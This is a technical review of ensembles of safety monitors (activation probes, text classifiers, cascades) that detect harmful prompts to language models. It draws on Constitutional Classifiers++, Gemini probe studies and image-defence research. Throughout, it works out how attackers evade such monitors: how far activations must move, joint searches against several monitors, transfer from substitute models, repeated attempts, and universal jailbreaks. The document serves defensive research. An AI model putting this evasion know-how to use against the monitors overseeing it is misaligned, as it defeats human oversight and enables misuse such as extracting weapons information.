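Suppose ten monitors each flag 1% of harmless prompts, independently of one another. A harmless prompt passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so under the any-member rule the system flags about 9.6% of harmless prompts. To hold the total at 1%, the developer has to limit each monitor's false-positive rate to 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%. This limit can be looser if the monitors' false alarms overlap. If all ten flagged the same harmless prompts, the total would be 1% without any adjustment.

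Stricter thresholds reduce the margins on harmful prompts. Suppose harmless activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 above a probe's average score on them, and one that flags 0.1% lies 3.09 above it. If a harmful prompt scores 5 above the harmless average on every probe, a single probe at 1% has a margin of 2.67, while each of ten probes at 0.1% has a margin of 1.91.

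If the ten probes are perpendicular, the attacker has to move the activation 1.91 × 3.16 = 6.04, a little over twice as far as for the single probe. If the cosine between each pair is 0.5, the distance is 1.91 × 1.35 = 2.58, which is less than for the single probe. The probes' false alarms would partly overlap, so the developer could relax the thresholds to about 3.03, but that raises the distance only to 2.66, which is still no improvement on the single probe. For a prompt with a higher starting score, the stricter thresholds would reduce the distance by a smaller proportion, but the extra distance still couldn't exceed 41%.

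Averaging works better in this example. With equal margins, it requires the same displacement as the any-member rule, but random variation partly cancels out in the average, so the threshold can be much lower. For ten perpendicular probes, the average score on harmless prompts has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a threshold of 0.74 flags 1% of them. The harmful prompt still has an average score of 5, so the attacker has to move its activation 13.5 to evade the monitor. If each pair of probes has a cosine of 0.5, that distance is 4.4. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) cites earlier work that also found that averaging linear classifiers can make them harder to evade.

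Two things limit this advantage. The average of several linear probes on one activation is itself a linear probe, so a better-trained single probe could do as well. Averaging also fails when only one probe detects the harm. If one probe scores 5 above its harmless average and nine score at theirs, the ten scores are on average only 0.5 above, and the prompt passes. The any-member rule would flag it, since 5 is well above that rule's threshold of 3.09.

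The arithmetic also relies on false-positive rates that may not hold in use. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that their middle-layer probe flagged 1.8% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of harmless prompts on topics close to the harmful ones. Under the any-member rule, a system that includes such a probe would flag at least 26% of those prompts.

### Three combined image defences

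The best-known test of combined defences dates from 2017 and used image classifiers. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They attacked three ensembles with full knowledge of each and measured how far the altered images were from the originals, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The first ensemble, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The second adds specialist networks, each trained on a subset of the classes, to a general classifier. The third combines three separately designed detectors, any of which can flag the image.

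| Ensemble and images | Distance for the comparison system | Distance for the ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST digits | 3.86 (colour reduction alone) | 4.76 | +23% |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.945 (colour reduction alone) | 0.601 | −36% |
| General classifier plus specialists, MNIST | 1.38 (one classifier) | 2.50 | +81% |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 (no detector) | 0.18 | about +60% |

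He et al. conclude that combining weak defences isn't enough, because all these changes remain small. The percentages can't be ranked, since only the feature-squeezing rows compare an ensemble with its strongest member. The specialists' 81% may also overstate the benefit of combining networks, because that attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, while the attack behind the 1.38 figure seems to have allowed any wrong label. For the 33 images whose chosen label was one commonly confused with the correct label, the average distance was 1.86.

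The fall of 36% looks odd, because an image that evades the combination should usually evade colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes. Colour reduction removes the gradient, and He and colleagues say their search had to find images that worked by chance. A distance found by a search is only an upper limit on the smallest change, so part of any measured gain may come from a weak search. The multi-layer image defence that failed its re-evaluation had the same problem.

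They attribute the three-detector ensemble's weakness to transfer. Two of the detectors were trained on altered images, one using the pixels and the other the network's inner layers. Images altered against one of these fooled the other 43% of the time in one direction and 51% in the other. The third detector estimates how common an image's final-layer activation is, much like an anomaly detector. Images altered against either trained detector fooled it at least 92% of the time, but images altered against it fooled the trained detectors only 18% and 21% of the time.

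Bailey and colleagues found the opposite pattern in language models, where inputs altered against an anomaly detector also evaded some trained probes. But He and colleagues don't give a baseline. If the density-based detector already missed most altered images, the 92% would reflect its weakness rather than transfer.

### A probe combined with a separate text classifier

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). It tested monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. Each monitor was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

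The main probe reads all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers. It has a weight for every coordinate at every layer, so its score is the sum of one linear score per layer, with all the weights trained together. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this probe, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. High scores at some layers can make up for low scores at others, which would help against jailbreaks that lower the score at only a few layers. But the test was static, so it doesn't show how the probe would perform against an adaptive attacker.

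Anthropic compared the probe with two classifiers that read the text of the conversation. The small one was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one was about a third of its size. The probe did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one. The researchers then combined pairs of monitors by taking a weighted average of their scores:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

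The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone. Combining the two text classifiers took more computation but helped only modestly. For each pair, the researchers chose the α that worked best on the test set, so all the combined results look somewhat better than they would on new data. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

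To explain the difference, the researchers calculated Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two monitors rank the attacks by score. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe uses different signals, even though it was trained on labels from a text classifier.

Rank correlation doesn't directly measure shared misses, though. Suppose two monitors score 1,000 attacks, and both miss only the same 14, which each monitor scores lowest. If their rankings are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is only about 0.04, even though they share every miss. The lower attack success rate is better evidence that the monitors complement each other. A joint miss rate at the chosen thresholds would have been even more informative.

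Another weakness of the comparison is that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, at thresholds that gave the same false-positive rate on WildChat. Some of the probe's success against weapons-related jailbreaks may therefore come from flagging more scientific text in general, which would mean more false positives for researchers who use Claude.

### The production cascade under attack

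The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on an escalated exchange depends on both scores:

z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final threshold were zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give a weighted sum of −0.25, and the exchange would pass. An attacker can therefore evade the system by keeping either the probe's score below the escalation threshold or the weighted sum below the final threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

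Anthropic also offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to attack four versions of its defence. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the earlier system |
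|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| Production cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the production cascade were as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of revealing one or none. At the earlier system's rate, that chance would still be about 12%. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one person may make thousands of similar attempts. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway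 through.

No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the production cascade, meaning a strategy that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The bounty participants hadn't found one for the cascade of text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, but Anthropic built and tested the system itself. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison, putting equal effort into attacking each version.

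### Gemini's probes on unfamiliar kinds of prompt

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied distribution shift, where prompts differ in kind from those in the training data. They trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on data that included very long prompts and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The table shows some of the results, including those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to judge each request.

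| Share of prompts | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
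| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result as its score. A short harmful passage therefore keeps its effect on the score even in a prompt of nearly a million tokens. This scoring method did little to improve detection of attacks rewritten as stories, and the probe missed twice as many of these as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. But Flash missed more of the known jailbreaks and long attacks. Small differences in miss rates mean little because false-positive rates differ between the columns.

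A cascade can benefit from these complementary weaknesses only if the probe passes the right prompts to Flash. If a story pushes the probe's score below the lower threshold, the prompt never reaches Flash. Across all the test data, a cascade of the selected probe and Flash still made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Errors were lowest when the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, and rose when it passed more. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

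For the story prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, and another model checked that the reply was still harmful. The prompts therefore don't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps revising a prompt against the probe. The researchers chose this simpler method because an earlier version that revised each prompt after feedback was not much more effective.

### Measuring what an attack costs

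He et al. measure an attacker's effort by the size of the change to the input. This makes some sense for images, because a large change may alter what the picture shows. But an attacker who writes prompts can replace every word as long as the model still gives the harmful answer, so the number of words changed, or the distance an activation moves, is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

The number of attempts an attacker needs is a better measure of the effort involved. If a monitor misses 5% of an attacker's rewordings at random, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average. Evading two such monitors at once takes an average of 400 attempts if their misses are independent, but only about 32 if their misses have a correlation of 0.6, because both then miss 3.1% of rewordings. Failed attempts also leave a record, which makes them riskier for the attacker when the provider bans accounts that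 repeatedly trigger its monitors.

Time is another common measure of an attacker's effort. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading models, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one, and more than 7 hours in the other. The times aren't quite comparable, because the 10-minute jailbreak used a publicly known method, while the expert had to develop a new one for the other system. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, later attackers avoid most of the work of finding it.

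Times also vary by subject. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work could become a less useful measure.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the total money spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It notes that this average can mislead, because a real attacker may need only one jailbreak and many of those counted may be slight variants of each other. If a team spends $9,000 to find its first jailbreak and another $1,000 on 99 variants, the average cost is $100, but an attacker starting from nothing would have to spend $9,000.

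Even when an attack gets past the monitors, it can make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the reply, using difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, but only 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Bailey and colleagues likewise found that evading monitors made a model worse at a complex coding task. A combination of monitors that forces attackers to use heavier disguises could therefore reduce the harm from attacks it fails to stop.

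That benefit isn't guaranteed, and the gap between the two attacks on Claude suggests that some disguises do much less damage than others. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and reports that the prohibited information they extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

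## Making monitors fail on different inputs

Developers can try to make their monitors fail on different inputs by training the monitors to differ, choosing ones that already differ, hiding or randomising which ones they use, or retraining on inputs that evaded detection. Most of these methods reduce transfer from one monitor to another, but they do much less against an attacker who searches for inputs that evade all the monitors at once.

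### Penalties on agreement and on aligned gradients

Nothing in ordinary training pushes two probes apart. A developer can add a penalty that does, and train both probes together to minimise

L₁ + L₂ + λ·cos²φ

Here L₁ and L₂ are the two probes' cross-entropy losses, and φ is the angle between the gradients of their scores with respect to the prompt's tokens, not the activation. The parameter λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to make the probes differ. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

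Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, instead penalised agreement between the outputs of image classifiers that choose among many classes. Their method lets all the members of an ensemble favour the correct class but pushes them to spread the remaining probability differently over the wrong ones. This can't work for a monitor that only separates harmful from harmless, because there is only one wrong class.

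### How gradients and smoothness limit transfer

Perpendicular gradients limit transfer only if they stay roughly perpendicular as the input changes. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) therefore penalised abrupt changes in each model's gradient as well as alignment between the models' gradients, and proved bounds on transfer that depend on both.

A simplified version of the bound shows why both matter. Suppose an attacker moves an input a distance t directly against monitor A's gradient. Let |g| be the length of monitor B's gradient at the starting point, and let β be the most that B's gradient can change per unit of distance. B's score then falls by at most

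t|g|cos φ + βt²/2

The first term is the earlier first-order approximation, which treats B's gradient as constant. After a distance r, the gradient has changed by at most βr, and integrating this bound from r = 0 to r = t gives the second term.

Suppose a prompt scores 3 above B's threshold, with t = 4, |g| = 1 and cos φ = 0.2. If β is zero, B's score falls by 0.8. If β is 0.1, it falls by at most 1.6, so B still flags the prompt. If β is 0.5, the bound rises to 4.8 and no longer rules out a miss. A linear probe's score has β = 0 as a function of the activation, but not as a function of the text, because the language model that turns text into activations isn't linear.

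The bound covers only an attacker who moves directly against A's gradient. An attacker who knows about both monitors can choose a direction that lowers both scores. For two perpendicular linear probes with equal margins, evading both takes only 41% more distance than evading one.

A single probe can provide that extra distance too. Suppose two perpendicular linear probes, with weights of length 1, both classify every training example correctly with a margin of at least m. The probe that adds their scores puts every harmful example at least 2m above its threshold, and its weight vector has length √2, so its margin is at least 1.41m. Training one probe for the largest possible margin would guarantee at least this margin on the training examples. For linear probes that read the same activation, a diversity penalty therefore helps mainly against an attacker who has seen only one of them.

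### What the penalties achieved on images

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, tested a gradient penalty on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained eight pairs of networks to have perpendicular gradients and eight pairs to have parallel ones, then altered images to fool one network in each pair and tested them on the other. The median transfer rate was about 17% for the perpendicular pairs and 92% for the parallel pairs. These rates seem to count only images to which both networks gave the same wrong label, so total transfer may have been higher.

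The researchers set the gradients deliberately, so their experiment is better evidence than a correlation. The paper also reports correlations of at least 0.99 between gradient similarity and transfer across versions of one defended network, but these are weaker evidence than they look. The versions differed in where they used an autoencoder, a network that removes noise by rebuilding its input. The researchers altered images to fool the version with autoencoders at all three possible points.

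With the strongest attack, these images fooled the partly defended versions that also had an autoencoder at the input between 78% and 96% of the time, but those without one at most 0.3% of the time. The cosine similarity of gradients was also higher for versions with the autoencoder (0.65 to 0.77) than for those without it (0.19 to 0.25). The correlation between gradient similarity and attack success therefore mostly shows that sharing the first component mattered.

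Adam and colleagues acknowledge that perpendicular gradients don't stop a search that alternates between two networks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) again attacked the ensemble that Pang and colleagues had trained with the output penalty, and found that a more thorough search removed much of its apparent robustness.

### Choosing monitors that already differ

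Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that knowing two language models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they will make different mistakes. A developer who chooses judges from different companies for that reason may therefore be disappointed. The paper cites two studies from 2025 in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou tested another predictor, based on how well a file-compression program compresses two models' replies together, but did not compare providers or model families themselves.

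If C(x) is the compressed size of reply x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of two replies joined together, their distance is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two replies compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together. Their distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If they had no patterns in common, they would compress to 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

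Two replies can also seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every reply, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances didn't predict. They applied the method to about 190,000 replies that 38 models gave to 100 open-ended prompts.

They then measured shared mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions, with five answers per model to each question. Suppose one model gives a certain wrong answer three times and the right answer twice, while another gives that wrong answer twice and the right answer three times. Of the 25 possible pairs of their answers, 6 match on the wrong answer and 6 are both right. The measure leaves out the pairs where both are right, so the result is 6 of the remaining 19 pairs, or 32%. Tieman and Markou then corrected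 for agreement expected by chance.

Models whose replies were further apart shared fewer mistakes. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' ability and the similarity in meaning of their replies. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Average chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. Difference in meaning barely predicted shared mistakes after controlling for ability.

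A correlation of −0.216 is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ranks. It also depended heavily on the shuffling step, since raw compression distance was associated with slightly *more* shared failure. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether ensembles of distant models perform better.

This measure can at best help shortlist monitors, because giving the same wrong answer to an exam question is a different kind of failure from missing a harmful prompt. A developer with enough missed prompts should count joint misses directly. But good monitors miss few prompts, so a measure based on ordinary replies could be useful if researchers showed that it also predicts misses. It wouldn't help in choosing between two probes on the same language model, since probes have no replies of their own to compare.

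### Detectors drawn at random

An attacker with a complete copy of a fixed detector can test inputs privately and send only those that pass. Even a detector that catches 99.9% of altered inputs will miss a few out of several thousand. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) proposes drawing detectors at random from a large bank for each input, so that the attacker can't know which ones will check it.

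Their detectors, called fingerprints, take little compute to produce. Each is the average activity of 50 randomly chosen units in the last layers of an image classifier. The developer keeps a fingerprint if its values differ enough between ordinary images of a class and images altered so that the classifier assigns them to that class. At test time, the system compares how probable the observed values would be for ordinary and altered images.

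On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method caught 93.6% to 99.9% of altered images, with false-positive rates from 1% to 5%. But the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detectors. The researchers also used the best 20 fingerprints out of 100,000 sampled for each class, so the reported rates seem to apply to a fixed set of good detectors rather than the random draws that are supposed to provide the security.

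Random selection helps only to the extent that the detectors in the bank fail on different inputs. Suppose the system draws three detectors at random, any of which can flag an input. An altered input that evades half of the bank passes with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. One that evades 95% of the bank passes 86% of the time, and one that evades every detector passes whichever three are drawn.

Fisher and colleagues argue that their fingerprints are nearly independent because they share few units. But different units can respond to the same change, and the selection step favours fingerprints that respond to the same attacks. Each fingerprint is also a linear probe with equal weights on 50 units, so a shift along a direction that many of them share would lower many scores at once, as in an ordinary ensemble of linear probes.

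The developer must also decide how often to draw. With a new draw for every attempt, an attacker whose input has a 12.5% chance of passing can keep sending it and will succeed after eight attempts on average. With one permanent draw per user, repeating a failed input is useless, but the user can learn from the verdicts because the draw stays the same. Banning users after a few flags would make new draws safer.

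Adam and colleagues had tested random selection in a different form, by switching their three autoencoders on or off at random for each image. Images altered against the undefended network fooled this system 14% of the time. When the search ran against the randomised system itself, the success rate rose to 98.4%, close to the 99.0% for the undefended network. They suggest that the search succeeded because there were only eight arrangements, and that a network with at least 25 layers would have too many for a search to cover, though they didn't test this. More arrangements wouldn't help much if many had the same weaknesses, as those with an autoencoder at the input did.

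### Secrecy in a production malware detector

Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network, to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the network, and Gmail used the same weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) found that changing a few bytes could send a file to the wrong scanner. The paper then examined how much protection a private version of the network would provide if attackers could still train their own substitutes.

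The simplest change tested was to train the private version from a new random seed. With ten altered bytes, attacks on the published weights succeeded about 90% of the time, but attacks found on one substitute worked on a differently seeded network only 35% of the time. Searching against several substitutes at once brought the success rate most of the way back up.

| Change to the private or published version | Benefit | Limit |
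|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Transfer at ten bytes falls to 35% | More substitutes recover most of the loss |
| Different architecture | Less transfer from a single substitute | Substitutes with varied architectures transfer better |
| Secret choice of which bytes to read | Much less transfer from a single substitute | Success exceeds 90% with thousands of substitutes |
| Penalty on aligned gradients | Less transfer from the published version | Substitutes trained with the same penalty transfer better |
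| Secret key that scrambles the input | About 20% success even with 50 altered bytes | Someone with the private weights and key can still evade it |

The gradient penalty is the same as in the digit experiment, except that the developer applies it to the published network so that input changes that fool this network are less likely to fool the private one. The penalty barely affected accuracy. But an attacker who knows about it can use it to train more variants, and changes that fool many variants are more likely to fool the private network.

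Google deployed the scrambling method. It divides the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption algorithm, with a secret key. Complete encryption uses more rounds and would destroy the patterns that the network needs to learn. Accuracy fell as the team added rounds. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. In the test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes with other keys. The attacks that still succeeded may not have been examples of transfer, since random changes of the same size also caused the network to misclassify files.

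Nasr and colleagues claim only that the method makes attacks take more effort. They also doubt that it would work as well on harder tasks, because file types differ so obviously that a network can recognise them even after scrambling.

The first and last methods in the table would do little for a linear probe. A new seed gives nearly the same weights, and a secret key fails if it only rotates the activations. Let R be a secret rotation matrix. If the original probe has weights w, then the probe trained on the rotated activations has weights Rw, and

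(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

The two probes give every prompt the same score, so an input that evades one will evade the other at the same threshold. To prevent this, a secret would have to change what the probe detects. The developer could keep secret the training prompts, the choice of layer or text added after the user's prompt, but the Gmail study tested none of these.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) monitors a language model's activations using a secret key. Its threat model covers attackers who know the method and build a surrogate with their own key, but not attackers who can query the real monitor. This omission is serious for a public service because users can often infer the monitor's verdict. In the Gmail study, submitting test files helped the attacker work out which bytes the network was reading.

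### Retraining on evading inputs

A developer can use adversarial training instead of keeping the probe secret. This means searching for inputs that evade the probe, labeling them as harmful, adding them to the training data and training again. Retraining changes the probe's boundary, so the developer then has to repeat the search against the new probe.

For a linear probe there is a shortcut. If an attacker can move an activation by a distance of at most ε, the worst move lowers the score by ε|w|, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. The loss on a harmful prompt becomes

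−log σ(w·h + b − ε|w|)

The probe in the first worked example has weights (3, 4), so |w| is 5. With ε = 0.4, training treats its score of 8 as 6. This favours probes with large margins, but it guards against displacements in every direction, including many that no edit to the text could produce. Running altered text through the language model gives more realistic training examples.

Jahed and Alouani retrained one model's prompt-injection probes on altered text. The new probes caught 80 to 100% of prompts with unseen alterations, but their majority vote also flagged about 15% of clean prompts, up from 6%, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

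The unseen alterations were also very similar to the training ones, because the same search had produced all ten by attacking the old probes. Ten is a small sample even for that kind of attack. If a probe caught ten out of ten independently chosen alterations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Trying each alteration on thousands of prompts wouldn't narrow this range much, because the uncertainty is about how the probe would handle new alterations.

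A larger sample would still contain only one kind of attack, made against a probe that the developer has since replaced. Suppose a probe flags activations whose first coordinate exceeds 2, and every evading input found so far lies near (1, 3). After retraining, the probe flags activations whose two coordinates sum to more than 2.5. It catches (1, 3) and any held-out example nearby. But it misses a different attack that moves the activation to (1, 0.5), as well as a harmful prompt at (4, −3) that the old probe flagged. Looking for these gaps requires a new search designed for the retrained probe. Jahed and Alouani report that the retrained probes strongly resisted direct searches, but give no success rate.

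In the Gmail study, adversarial training worked only against changes no larger than those used in training. Attackers who changed more bytes succeeded nearly every time. Training against larger changes raised that limit but lowered accuracy from 99% to 97% with 10-byte changes and to below 90% with 15-byte changes.

Retraining could also make an ensemble less diverse. If a developer adds the same evading inputs to every probe's training data, the probes may all learn the same new cue, such as odd text at the end of a prompt. An attack without that cue could then evade them all. Training each probe on evading inputs found by a different kind of search might make the probes less likely to fail on the same inputs, though none of the studies here tried it.

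A developer can also train the monitored model so that small changes to the input move its activations less. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that adversarial training of an image classifier improved detection without any change to the detector. Doing the same for a large language model would be expensive, and the developer would have to recheck every probe because the activations would change.

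Moving the point where a probe reads the activations may work better than retraining. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos reduced the detection rate of probes reading a single token by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding text with typos to the training data left a gap of 3.7 points. Placing a fixed text after the user's message, as *Prompted to Discriminate* does, and reading the activation there left a gap of 0.6 points. The model processes the fixed text in a separate branch, so this text doesn't affect the reply. The typos weren't chosen to evade the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the new position would hold up against a search for inputs that do.
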